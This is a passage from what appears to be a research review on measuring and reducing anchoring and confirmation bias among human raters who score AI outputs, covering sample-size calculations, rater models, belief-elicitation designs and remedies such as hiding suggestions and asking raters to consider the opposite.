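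The last design records a rater's own score before she sees anyone else's. If she gives a 4, sees a colleague's 6 and changes her score to 5, she has moved halfway toward the colleague's score. Her first score may also anchor her, so this design could underestimate how much the colleague's score would influence her in normal work. Comparing these raters with a second group that sees the 6 from the start would show how much difference the first score makes.

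### How many ratings a test needs

An effect as small as 0.03 takes a lot of data to find. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of b1 is about 1/√n, where n is the number of ratings that have a predecessor. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors in size. This gives

n = (2.8 / 0.03)² ≈ 8,700

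That is about 460 batches of 20, since the first item in each batch has no predecessor. If the quality measure explains half the variance in scores, about 4,400 ratings are enough. Correlated errors among a rater's scores can increase the number needed.

The good raters in the translation data supplied 48,216 ratings, which is more than enough for this test. The headline data had only 1,000 ratings for each emotion, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.09 or larger, so the lack of a significant result there doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one in the translations.

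Planting a middling answer after extreme ones requires fewer ratings. If one group sees it after a high-scoring answer and the other after a low-scoring one, and those two answers' scores differ by three standard deviations, an effect of 0.03 should shift the planted answer's score by 0.09 standard deviations. Detecting this shift takes about 1,900 ratings in each group. The calculation assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the difference and doesn't reverse into a contrast effect, where raters score the planted answer further from the preceding one. Suggested labels have much larger effects. If a suggestion raises the share of raters who choose a label from 50% to 60%, fewer than 400 ratings in each group are enough to detect it.

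### Rater models from educational testing

Exam boards have the same problem of separating a candidate's ability from an examiner's strictness. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) describes two families of models for this. The facets model treats a score as the result of the candidate's ability, the difficulty of the item and the severity of the rater. In its many-category form, it can be written as

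log( P(score k) / P(score k − 1) ) = ability − difficulty − severity − threshold for score k

The hierarchical rater model instead assumes that each piece of work has a true category, which the rater's score reflects imperfectly. Researchers have begun to apply these models to AI. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses a facets model to separate raters' severity from the quality of the outputs in OpenAI's summarisation ratings.

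A standard facets model assumes that a rater's severity stays the same, so it can't detect anchoring. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) adds an anchoring term for each rater, which links severity on the current item to the quality of the previous one, and a curve for how well raters in general tell good items from bad as they work through a batch. The anchoring term applies to severity rather than to the score, so its sign is easy to misread. A positive value means that the rater gets stricter after a good item, which is contrast, whereas a positive b1 in the regression means assimilation.

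Mignemi and colleagues tested the model on 100 people who each smelled 10 odours and rated them on four scales. The raters' ability to tell the odours apart improved by more than a quarter between the first odour and the eighth or ninth. The estimates of anchoring were much less certain, and even the very large effects estimated for some raters had 95% intervals that included zero. Ten items are too few to measure one person's tendency to anchor, so a developer shouldn't use estimates like these to label individual raters as biased.

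The order of the odours also did little to explain the ratings. Adding the anchoring term and the practice curve improved the model by about 14 points on a standard measure of predictive accuracy. Allowing for each rater's reaction to each odour, and for how each odour was rated on each scale, had improved it by about 1,500 points.

The model also implies a test based on agreement between raters. If two raters both tend to assimilate, they should agree more on an answer when they have just seen the same item than when they have just seen different ones. If one assimilates and the other contrasts, having just seen the same item should make them agree less. Mignemi and colleagues estimated this for one pair of raters with opposite tendencies. Their agreement on an odour was 0.28 when both had rated the same odour just before it and 0.37 when it was the first odour both rated, but the uncertainty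 was too large to be confident of a difference.

### Inconsistent raters and tired raters

Ghafouri and colleagues propose that developers check whether raters have stable opinions by asking for the same rating again later, rewording the item, changing the order of presentation, or comparing answers to several items about the same value. They applied the first two checks to existing data. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, the same person's scores for near-identical items differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). One rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful a prompt is, scores differed by at least 15 points in 36% of pairs, though the paired prompts were less alike.

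As noted earlier, PluriHarms also found that removing inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm. The more consistent half of its raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Part of this difference may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

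These checks don't identify anchoring. The rater who gave "Hello" a 10 and then a 100 may have had no opinion, misread the scale or been clicking through quickly. To attribute this to anchoring, an analyst would need to find that the high score followed other high scores and that the pattern held across many raters. Anchored raters can also pass a repeat test perfectly if the software shows the same suggested score each time an answer appears and they always follow it.

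Fatigue and distress are other explanations to rule out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes checking whether preferences shift as raters spend longer on the task or see more disturbing material. No rater data yet supports the hypothesis that they do, but developers could easily keep the information needed for the proposed audit. Timestamps show session length and the gaps between ratings, and the share of sensitive prompts among a rater's recent items gives a rough measure of exposure. An analyst can also look for sudden changes when a developer updates the instructions or the model.

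Fatigue should change ratings over minutes or hours, whereas the preceding item should affect the next rating immediately. If raters' preferences drift but their scores don't depend on the item just before, anchoring on that item is an unlikely cause of the drift. The number of raters can overstate how much independent information the ratings provide, because people who share a vendor and a schedule may drift together. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* calculates that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

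### Tests for preference pairs

A rater who chooses between two answers has no score to carry over to the next pair, but she may still avoid or repeat her last choice. The regression then becomes

log-odds of choosing the left answer = quality gap + the rater's side preference + b1 × (1 if she chose left last time, otherwise 0)

If b1 is −0.2, a rater who chooses the left answer 50% of the time after choosing right will choose it only 45% of the time after choosing left. It takes about 4,400 choices to reliably detect an effect of −0.169, the smaller of the two effects that Mathur and colleagues found among good raters in yes/no tasks. More choices are needed if many pairs have an obvious winner, because choices on those pairs provide little evidence about bias.

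The software should assign answers to the left and right at random, so that the better answer is equally likely to appear on either side regardless of the previous comparison. The analyst still has to allow for each rater's side preference. A rater who usually picks the left answer will seem anchored to her previous choice, just as a generous rater will seem anchored to her previous score. If raters also mark how much better an answer is, the original regression can test whether a strong preference on one pair leads to a stronger or weaker one on the next.

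When raters see an AI's suggested winner for each pair of responses, a developer could measure the effect by hiding the suggestion on a random tenth of the pairs. If raters agree with the hidden suggestions 70% of the time and with the visible ones 82% of the time, seeing a suggestion raises agreement by 12 percentage points. To separate anchoring from sensible trust in a good AI rater, the developer could also choose the suggested winner at random on a few pairs and tell raters so.

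Existing Arena data allow only a limited version of these tests. After each vote, the site reveals which models wrote the answers, then picks two new models and gives both the winning answer as part of the conversation. The vote therefore changes the next task as well as influencing the voter. LMArena found that Google's Gemini models did worse after the first vote in a session, but that the drop was smaller when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. The smaller drop doesn't show that voters were anchored, because Gemini models may continue answers from their own family more easily.

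It is easier to test whether voters tend to switch sides, because both new models receive the same winning answer. If later votes also make up 30% of the released data, about 40,000 votes follow another in the same session, enough to detect a shift of around two percentage points. Without user IDs, a tendency to repeat the same side could just reflect people who always prefer that side. A tendency to switch would be more convincing, because a fixed side preference makes switching less common.

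## How can confirmation bias be detected in rating data?

To detect confirmation bias, an analyst needs to know what a rater believed before she saw the answers and how good the answers really were. A log of everything on the rater's screen covers most anchors, but not her beliefs. If the analyst knows both her beliefs and the quality of the answers, a regression can show whether beliefs affect choices, and experiments can narrow down why. Most of these methods come from research on political opinion, and researchers don't seem to have tried them on commercial preference data.

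### Why choices alone can't show it

Raters' choices alone can't show whether confirmation bias affected them, however many choices are collected. Suppose one answer says reheated rice is safe, another says to throw it away, and 60% of raters prefer the first. The first answer may be better, and the raters may have judged it fairly. Or the answers may be equally good, and more raters already thought the rice was safe.

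Few public datasets record what raters believe. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) couldn't use two well-known datasets for *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* because PRISM doesn't include participants' positions on political issues and Community Alignment has no political prompts. They instead built PARETO, in which 7,434 Americans each gave their position on four political issues and then rated an AI answer about each one, without knowing which model wrote it. Recording positions before ratings is the right order for detecting confirmation bias, though participants rated single answers instead of choosing between two.

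When testing for confirmation bias, it matters whether annotators report their views before or after reading the text they rate. In *I understand your perspective* (2026), annotators chose which of two messages was more likely to change someone's mind and marked whether they agreed with each one. They marked their agreement after reading the messages, so a persuasive message could have led them both to agree with it and to choose it.

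The measure of quality can also be biased. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) argues that people's ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. The researchers measured performance with an AI rater, then had three people score a sample of the same work without seeing the AI rater's scores. The AI rater's averages were 3.85 for work produced with GPT models and 3.56 for work produced with Claude models, a gap of 0.29. The human averages were 3.52 and 3.40, a gap of 0.12. An analyst who relied only on the AI rater would expect fair raters to favour GPT more than the human scores justify, and might conclude that fair raters were biased toward Claude.

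### Regressing choices on beliefs

The basic test is a logistic regression:

log-odds of choosing the left answer = side preference + b1 × quality gap + b2 × agreement

Agreement is 1 if only the left answer matches the rater's belief, −1 if only the right one does, and 0 if both or neither do. If b2 is 0.4 and the answers are equally good, a rater with no preference for the left or right side chooses the answer that matches their belief 60% of the time.

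Suppose answer A says the rice is safe and answer B says it isn't. Raters who already believed it was safe choose A 70% of the time, and those who believed it was dangerous choose A 50% of the time. About 90 raters in each group are enough to reliably detect a gap this large, so the analyst can be fairly confident that belief is related to the choice. But the gap doesn't show which group is biased. That depends on how often a fair rater would choose A:

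| Fair share for A | Believers (70%) | Non-believers (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 points too high | Fair |
| 60% | 10 points too high | 10 points too low |
| 70% | Fair | 20 points too low |

Without an outside measure of quality, the regression gives a b2 of 0.42 and a fair share of about 60%. It splits the gap this way only because the formula assumes that belief influences both groups equally. To check this assumption, the analyst needs an outside measure of quality and a separate coefficient for each group. If experts who checked every claim found the answers equally good, a fair rater would choose A half the time, and the bias would be in the believers' ratings.

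A rater's knowledge can also be mistaken for confirmation bias. People who think properly chilled rice is safe may know more about food, and so recognise a good answer. If the quality measure misses part of A's advantage, their knowledge will look like bias. To check for this, the analyst can estimate b2 separately for true and false beliefs. If only raters with true beliefs tend to choose the answer that agrees with them, knowledge is the more likely explanation.

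A dataset with 10,000 ratings but only 12 claims can mislead, because one claim that provokes unusually strong reactions could produce most of the measured effect of belief. The analyst should let that effect vary between claims as well as between raters.

The same regression could help explain sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues note that raters who reward agreement with a user's false belief may share that belief, or may just find the agreeable answer kinder. An analyst could distinguish these causes by including agreement with the rater and agreement with the user as separate terms. This requires some raters to disagree with the user, so it can't work when raters write their own prompts and state their own views in them. The mixed-pair bias statistic described earlier doesn't separate the two causes.

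Believers and non-believers may also differ in age, education or trust in AI. An experiment can avoid this by giving people a belief at random, as Dandekar and colleagues did with their videos of good and bad driving. But a belief someone has just picked up from a video may have less influence than one they have held for years.

### Reversing the stance

Another way to control for quality is to write two answers that differ only in which side they support. For example, one answer could argue that cities should ban diesel cars and the other that they shouldn't, with the same structure, the same number of sources and equally strong evidence. If raters judge only the quality of the argument, supporters and opponents of a ban should give similar verdicts.

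*Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) describes a 2013 experiment by Dan Kahan that used two very closely matched versions of a task. Participants took a short reasoning test and then judged how valid it was. Some read that people who accept climate change score higher on the test, and others read that climate sceptics do. People on the left rated the test as more valid in the first version, and people on the right did the opposite. The test was the same in both versions, so its quality can't explain the difference.

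Most answers are harder to match. Tappin and colleagues acknowledge that their political statements weren't perfectly balanced, since the pro-Republican ones were more often attacks on the other party. One was that only 10 cents of every dollar given to the Clinton Foundation goes to charity, while a pro-Democrat statement was that wages rose under Obama. People may react differently to attacks than to praise, whichever side a statement favors.

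Wording problems that affect all raters equally largely cancel out when supporters and opponents of a ban are compared. Suppose 70% of supporters and 30% of opponents choose the pro-ban answer when the pair is well matched. If the anti-ban answer is clumsily written, and this adds 0.4 to everyone's log-odds of choosing the pro-ban answer, those figures rise to 78% and 39%. The gap between the groups barely changes, so the analyst would still find that belief matters. But supporters now choose the answer on their side 78% of the time and opponents only 61%, so supporters wrongly look more biased. A loaded phrase that irritates only one group is worse, because it changes the gap.

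PARETO includes answers that GPT-5.4 wrote from each side of an issue. On a scale from 0 to 1, conservatives gave the conservative answers an average approval of 0.74, and liberals gave them 0.48. Conservatives gave the liberal answers an average of 0.47, and liberals gave them 0.75. The raters' beliefs strongly influenced their approval, but this isn't necessarily bias, because Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions of values, and people can legitimately approve of answers they agree with.

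The fairness ratings are more suspicious. Participants rated an answer that argued only for their side about as fair as one that presented both sides. They may have taken "fair" to mean "reasonable", and nobody saw the two versions side by side. Still, agreeing with a one-sided answer shouldn't make it seem fairer.

Even a perfectly matched pair doesn't show why people favour their side. Tappin and colleagues point out that reversing a conclusion changes both whether it fits a person's politics and whether it fits her beliefs about the subject. As with the capital punishment studies, some of the extra suspicion of opposing conclusions may be reasonable. A developer can reduce this problem by asking raters about something that doesn't depend on the conclusion, such as whether an answer cites a source for each claim.

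### Asking before and after the evidence

In staged elicitation, the rater states her belief, sees evidence and then states her belief again or gives her final rating. An analyst who knows how strong the evidence is can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much her belief should change.

Tappin and colleagues asked 501 people how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true. After each judgement, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, knowing that it was right two-thirds of the time. They later judged every statement again. Someone who starts at 60% and sees TRUE should move to 75%, so if she says 80%, she has moved 5 points too far. People show confirmation bias if they move too far when the evidence is welcome and not far enough when it isn't.

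This method and reversed conclusions can produce different results. In Kahan's experiment, the best reasoners showed the largest political gap, which suggested that they were the most biased. In the staged experiment, the best reasoners came closest to the correct beliefs overall, with little sign of extra political bias. This could be partly because Kahan's experiment measured what people thought of the evidence, while the staged experiment measured what they believed afterwards. A developer should therefore record both a final rating and the final belief.

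Real evidence rarely comes with a known reliability. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, propose a test that doesn't need one. If people weigh evidence correctly, their starting belief shouldn't predict which way they will move. The analyst therefore fits

change in belief = b0 + b1 × starting belief + error

and checks whether b1 is zero. If people who start at 80% end at 84% on average, and people who start at 20% end at 16%, b1 is 8/60, or 0.13. Beliefs are becoming more extreme in a predictable way. He and colleagues found this pattern widely in language models but didn't test human raters. The three confidence ratings that Recchia and colleagues collected for each question would suit it well.

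The test assumes that human raters' starting beliefs are well calibrated. If raters who say 80% are right 95% of the time, good evidence will move most of them upward, and b1 will be positive even if they are unbiased. Random error in the starting beliefs has the opposite effect, because someone who says 95% by chance will probably give a lower figure next time. If this error makes up 10% of the variance, an unbiased group will have a b1 of about −0.10, which could hide a real bias of the same size. A control group that states its beliefs twice without seeing evidence shows how large this effect is.

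*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) reports an experiment in which about 1,000 people answered factual questions on subjects such as crime and refugees. They answered each question with a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true figure was either higher or lower than their answer, and judged whether it came from a source that always tells the truth or one that always lies. Since they considered both messages equally likely to be true, neither gave them a reason to change their view of the source. But they thought messages that suited their political party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with the same result.

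A developer could adapt this for preference pairs. If a rater guesses that traffic causes 40% of a city's air pollution, the developer could show her two answers that differ only in their figures, one above her guess and one below it, by amounts she would consider equal. Strictly speaking, this would measure a preference for what she wants to be true rather than for what she already believes, since both answers contradict her guess equally.

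Staged elicitation, which measures a rater's beliefs before she sees new evidence, can detect whether she misweighs that evidence, but not whether her starting belief was justified. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* shows, for a natural model of belief, that a person who leans toward what she wants to believe can behave exactly like an unbiased person with a different starting belief. Suppose the evidence a rater has seen justifies even odds that rice is dangerous, but her wish to be right triples those odds, so she says 75%. She then reads something that is twice as likely to be true if rice is dangerous, and moves to odds of 6 to 1, or 86%. An unbiased rater who started at 75% would end at the same figure.

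### What search logs can add

Rating software can record which claims a rater looks up, what she types into the search box and how long she spends on each answer. These records could reveal one-sided checking, which the final choice doesn't show. Suppose a rater uses eight of her ten searches to check the answer she disagrees with. That answer may contain more doubtful claims, so the analyst should compare her searches with those of raters who hold the opposite view. If they also mostly check that answer, its content is probably the reason, but if they mostly check the other one, the raters' beliefs are the more likely reason.

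The wording of a rater's searches can also be evidence of unequal checking. A search for "reheated rice food poisoning" will return different pages from a search for "is reheated rice safe". But one-sided searches aren't evidence of the rater's motive, because the positive test strategy that Klayman and Ha described also leads to them.

A developer could test whether unequal checking affects the ratings by planting one factual error in each answer, with all the errors about equally hard to spot. If raters catch 60% of the errors in answers they disagree with and 40% in answers they agree with, they are applying different standards. Because the developer knows what the errors are, the test doesn't require a judgement about how good the answers are overall. However, raters may find errors more easily in answers they disagree with because they know more about the arguments against those views.

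### Inferring the bias from the labels

Gemalmaz and Yin (2021), in *Accounting for Confirmation Bias in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, try to estimate raters' bias and the correct labels at the same time, without asking raters what they believe. Their raters sorted political statements into facts and opinions. The instructions said to ignore whether a statement was accurate and whether they agreed with it, so any influence of their politics was an error. The model assumes that people are more willing to call a statement factual when it fits their values:

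P(rater says "factual") = exp(−a × [(1 − p) × (s − c)² + p × z])

Here c is the rater's position on a scale from 0 (very liberal) to 1 (very conservative), and s is the statement's position on the same scale. The true label z is 0 for a fact and 1 for an opinion. The parameter p measures how much the rater relies on the true label rather than her values. At 1 she shows no confirmation bias, and at 0 she relies only on her values. A higher a makes all raters less willing to say "factual".

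Take a conservative statement with an s of 0.9, and set a to 2 and p to 0.5. The model then predicts how often two raters will call it factual:

| Rater | If it is a fact | If it is an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative (c = 0.8) | 99% | 36% |
| Liberal (c = 0.1) | 53% | 19% |

The conservative rater is about 64 times as likely to label a conservative statement "opinion" when it really is an opinion as when it is a fact. For the liberal rater, the ratio is only 1.7, because she often labels conservative facts "opinion" too. The model therefore gives much more weight to a rater who rejects a statement from her own side. A "factual" label counts equally from both raters, since the ratio is about 2.7 for each.

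None of these values is known in advance, so Gemalmaz and Yin use an algorithm called expectation-maximisation. It starts with guesses for the raters' values and biases, and uses them to calculate the probability that each statement is a fact. It then adjusts the guesses to make the observed labels more likely, given those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Because a bad starting guess can lead to a bad solution, Gemalmaz and Yin run the algorithm three times. One run is designed to order the raters and another to order the statements. The third starts from the results of those two, and they keep the run that fits the labels best.

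One study tested for confirmation bias by correlating workers' politics with the direction of their errors. It had 110 American crowdworkers each label 12 statements about gun control, and found fairly weak evidence of bias. Across all the statements, the correlation was only −0.09, which is not significant. For the three hardest statements it was −0.26, which is significant, but the researchers had tried several overlapping sets of hard statements.

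The algorithm nearly always recovered the correct labels more accurately than seven other methods, including a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of raters. But the test used only 12 statements, so a single statement changes accuracy by more than 8 percentage points. In simulations, the algorithm's advantage was largest when raters were very biased and politically divided. Those simulations generated labels from the same formula the algorithm assumes, which favours it, but a majority vote could still do better when raters rarely said "factual" and their values were balanced.

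### What the model has to assume

The algorithm can do without a direct measure of belief because it assumes that values fall on one scale, that one of the two labels is more flattering, and that each rater's bias is the same for every statement. It also needs raters with different values. If all the raters are at 0, with a and p as before, they will call a fact at the opposite end of the scale factual 37% of the time, and an opinion at their own end just as often. The algorithm can't tell these statements apart. Raters at 1 would make it possible to distinguish them, because they would call the fact factual every time and the opinion only 14% of the time.

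In the simulations where most raters had similar values, the algorithm did no better than the best existing methods. This is a serious limitation for RLHF, because a bias does the most damage when most raters share it.

The formula also leaves little room for ordinary mistakes. It assumes that a rater with a p of 1 always labels facts correctly, so if she misclicks, the algorithm has to attribute the error to confirmation bias. Gemalmaz and Yin measured how well they recovered the labels but didn't check whether their estimates of each rater's bias were right, so a developer shouldn't use those estimates to dismiss individual raters.

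Preference pairs would need a different formula, because neither answer is automatically the one the rater's bias favors. One option is to add a term to the Bradley–Terry model for how much closer answer A is to the rater's values than answer B. The algorithm would then have to infer each rater's values, each answer's position and each answer's quality from the choices alone. If nearly all the raters lean one way, it again can't separate an answer's quality from its agreement with their values.

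### The cost of asking raters what they believe

Developers may prefer to use a rater's politics or demographics as a proxy for her specific beliefs. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm* calls political outlook a "decent proxy" for the group ties that shape people's identities. But a proxy that works for one subject may fail for another. In PARETO, people's views on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with whether they were generally liberal or conservative. The most obvious proxy also isn't always the best. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) found that when people labelled comments on LGBTQ+ news, their politics divided them more than their sexual orientation did.

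A poor proxy usually makes the effect look smaller. In the rice example, believers chose answer A 70% of the time and non-believers 50%. If the analyst sorts raters into two equal groups using a proxy that classifies 80% of them correctly, the groups choose A 66% and 54% of the time, and the 20-point gap shrinks to 12. A proxy can also create a false effect if it is related to something else that influences ratings, such as trust in AI.

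Asking raters directly avoids this, but many won't answer. More than half the annotators studied by Beck and colleagues didn't take the survey about their attitudes to AI. They were about as accurate as those with more favourable attitudes, so an analysis that left them out would have given too much weight to sceptics. Asking may also influence raters, who could feel obliged to defend an opinion they have just stated. Asking a week earlier, among unrelated questions, should reduce this effect.

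Raters also have good reasons to keep their opinions private. If a developer stores a rater's views on abortion or religion next to her worker ID, the record could embarrass her, or make her lose work if a vendor sees it. The regression needs only a code for which answer in each pair agrees with her views, so an outside researcher could run the survey, send the developer the codes and delete the opinions. Anyone who can read the answers can still infer a rater's views from the codes, so the developer should store the codes separately from her name and report results only for groups.

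## What reduces anchoring and confirmation bias among raters?

The most dependable remedies change what raters see and when, for example by hiding a suggested score until they have given their own. Telling raters to be careful does little, but asking them for reasons against their first impression seems to help. Developers can also correct ratings afterwards or limit what a reward model can learn from them. The training methods below look promising, but researchers have tested them on simulated or AI-generated labels, not on human ratings.

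### A separate random order for each rater

Shuffling the queue separately for each rater takes almost no effort, and averaging each item's ratings should then remove much of the effect of the item before it. The evidence for this is arithmetic rather than experimental, because the translation raters studied by Mathur and colleagues all saw the items in the same order.

Shuffling stops the bias from consistently favouring one kind of answer, but if each preference pair gets only one rating, that rating remains as biased as before. Developers also can't shuffle the turns of a conversation. The opening items of a batch may need separate treatment, such as the calibration reviews that Toker and colleagues chose.

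### Hiding scores and model names

Rating software can keep a rater from anchoring on existing scores by hiding her colleagues' scores and her own earlier ones. It can also hide the names of the models and leave a slider blank until she clicks on it.

Hiding other people's scores removes some useful information. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) notes that earlier scores can help human raters calibrate when individual ratings are noisy. But a developer can hide a score from the rater and still use it. When one rater gives an answer a 4 and an equally reliable colleague gives it a 6, the developer can average the scores without showing them to either rater. If the colleague later turns out to be careless, the developer can reduce the weight of the 6. If the first rater had been influenced by the 6, reducing its weight would not undo its effect on that rater's score.

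If the developer only averages the scores, though, the rater doesn't see the colleague's reasons, which may include a strength or an error the rater missed. To share those reasons, the developer can let the two read each other's comments after both have submitted a score, and store the original scores alongside any revisions.

### Asking for a judgement before showing a suggestion

The same approach works for labels suggested by a model. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual project that labels text by the attributes of its speaker, annotators saw the model's output only after making their own judgement. The suggestions still caught examples the annotators had overlooked, such as an Italian speaker's remark that something didn't look vegetarian, which the model correctly labelled "vegetarian".

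*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested whether recording a diagnosis before seeing an AI's advice reduces anchoring. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked X-rays for 33 possible findings with help from an AI system. Eleven saw the AI's advice immediately, while the other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first. The system flagged a finding if its confidence was at least 0.6. Findings just above and just below this cutoff are about equally likely to be real, so a jump in diagnoses at the cutoff is probably due to the flag. The jump was 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the advice immediately and 11 points among those who diagnosed first.

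Recording a diagnosis first therefore roughly halved the flag's influence. Both groups spent about 190 seconds on each image, though the times varied too much to rule out a modest difference.

The drawback was that radiologists also made less use of good advice. The table gives their accuracy on the findings that radiologists were least likely to disagree about.

| | AI advice was right | AI advice was wrong |
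|---|---|---|
| Saw the advice immediately | 96% | 62% |
| Diagnosed first | 94% | 66% |

Immediate access to the AI's advice raised accuracy by 2 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4 when the advice was wrong. Immediate access would therefore improve overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about two thirds of the time. That threshold is imprecise because the figures are uncertain, but this AI was right about 94% of the time, so hiding its advice probably made the diagnoses slightly worse.

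A developer collecting training data may still prefer the slightly less accurate labels. Radiologists who follow an AI tend to repeat its errors, which don't cancel out when many labels are averaged. Independent labels matter even more if they will be used to test the AI.

After seeing the AI's advice, the radiologists revised only 5% of the findings on which they had disagreed with it, even though it was more accurate than they were. They may have distrusted it, or their own first diagnosis may have become an anchor. A developer who uses this method should keep both the first and the final rating, because the final one may not combine all the available information.

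### What it costs to hide a good suggestion

Whether hiding suggestions slows raters down depends on the task. *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023) found that labelling grammar from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long as correcting a parser's output, with similar accuracy. At that rate, a fixed budget buys about 41% fewer labels without suggestions. But the raters studied by Schroeder and colleagues averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions, and 66 to 91 seconds when they saw suggestions and answered an extra question about them, so hiding suggestions would not have slowed that project down.

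Suggestions can also improve the labels. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) reports higher accuracy and agreement among annotators who received them. The annotators still rejected 27% to 32% of the suggestions, and this share stayed stable over two rounds. Anchoring could explain the higher agreement, but it explains the higher accuracy less easily.

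A reasonable compromise is to show raters suggestions for routine labels where the model is usually right, and have them label a random share of items without suggestions. The developer can then use those labels to measure how much the suggestions influence raters and to evaluate the model.

### Warnings and appeals to fairness

Some anchors, such as the answer a rater has just read, can't be hidden. The simplest response is to warn the rater, but the evidence that this works is poor. Epley and Gilovich (2006), in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, studied anchors that people come up with themselves. For example, someone estimating the boiling point of water on Mount Everest may start from 100°C and adjust downward. A 2021 replication by Kroworsch and colleagues found evidence against the idea that warnings make people adjust further. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024), in *Need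 for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, also found strong anchoring that warnings didn't reduce.

Warnings may fail because they don't tell people how to correct their judgments. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, point out that to adjust for a bias, a person has to know its direction and size. A rater warned that earlier answers may influence her doesn't know whether to change her 5 to a 4 or a 6. She would need to know whether she tends toward assimilation or contrast, which researchers struggle to predict.

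These were laboratory experiments, and none of the participants were doing annotation work. A developer could test a warning by showing it to a random half of its raters. It could then use the planted middling answers described earlier to check whether the preceding answer affects those raters' scores less than the others'.

### Considering the opposite

A more specific instruction is to think of reasons why a first impression might be wrong. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested this in two experiments, one on how people evaluate evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They either told participants to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. Both methods reduced bias more than telling participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

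Mussweiler and colleagues tested the method on anchoring with 60 German car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter brought in a ten-year-old car with a dent, told some experts he thought it should sell for 2,800 marks and others 5,000 marks, and asked for their own estimates. Before they answered, he asked half of them what argued against his price.

| Average estimate, in marks | He suggested 5,000 | He suggested 2,800 | Gap |
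|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons requested | 3,563 | 2,520 | 1,043 |
| Reasons against his price requested | 3,130 | 2,783 | 347 |

Giving reasons cut the gap by two thirds, but the experimenter introduced the request by saying that a friend thought the price was too high or too low. Hearing that opinion could have shifted those experts' estimates on its own. When the suggested price was high, experts who gave more reasons tended to give lower estimates, which suggests that the reasons mattered, but that correlation was only marginally significant.

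The second experiment was less encouraging. Thirty-one students estimated the chances of two political events, including Helmut Kohl winning the next German election, after comparing each with a figure of 20% or 80% that they believed was random. Some listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it wouldn't, and others listed none. The arguments moved estimates in whichever direction they pointed, but the gap between estimates made after the high and low anchors didn't change significantly.

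Students who happened to argue against their anchor seem to have overcorrected. Their estimates were 0.26 standard deviations below average after a high anchor and arguments against the event, and 0.12 above average after a low anchor and arguments for it. These figures are rough because each group had only about ten people, but they suggest that listing reasons against an anchor pushes a judgement away from it without removing its influence. The push can be too weak or too strong, and Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that it can also distort a judgement that was already accurate.

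When a rater comparing two answers is about to choose A, the software could ask her to write down the best reason for choosing B. This suits confirmation bias well, because she has a definite view to argue against. It is harder to use against anchoring on the preceding item, since she may not know which way that item influenced her. If writing the reason adds 30 seconds to a three-minute comparison, the data cost about a sixth more. A developer could limit the request to pairs that raters mark as close, where bias is most likely to change the choice.

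### Showing arguments for both answers

Raters may not be able to think of a good argument for the other side, especially on a subject they don't know well, but the software can supply one. Rahman, Carro and their colleagues found that people became more accurate after reading a debate between two AI advisers, but not after hearing from only one adviser. Recchia and colleagues found a smaller benefit from showing people arguments for both answers, and none from giving them a list of research questions.

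This method takes more of the rater's time, because she has to read the arguments as well as the answers. The larger risk is that a language model can write a persuasive case for almost anything. If one answer is clearly right, giving both sides equal space may make a confident, correct rater doubt herself. Developers should therefore test the arguments on questions with known answers, and count how often raters switch from a right answer to a wrong one as well as the reverse.

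### Correcting the scores afterwards

If the ratings already exist, an analyst can try to estimate the influence of earlier items and subtract it, provided that influence follows a regular pattern. *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies* (Mozer, Pashler and colleagues, 2010) starts from the finding that people can't rate things in absolute terms and rely on recent experience as a reference point.

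A simple version uses the regression from the section on detecting anchoring. The analyst first estimates c, the effect of the previous score on the current one, and then calculates

corrected score = score − c × (previous score − the rater's average score)

The invented rater in that section had an average score of 4 and a c of 0.25. She scored one answer 5 right after giving a 6, and an equally good answer 4 right after giving a 2. The correction changes both scores to 4.5 (5 − 0.25 × 2 and 4 + 0.25 × 2). Finally, the analyst applies the correction to items with known true scores that weren't used to estimate c, and keeps it only if the errors shrink.

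In a more elaborate method, Mozer and colleagues treat the rater's private impressions as unknown quantities and infer the whole series together, using a conditional random field, a statistical model for sequences. In experiments where people judged lengths, the correction reduced their error by more than 20%. Such a correction would be harder to check on ratings of chatbot answers, because helpfulness can't be measured the way length can.

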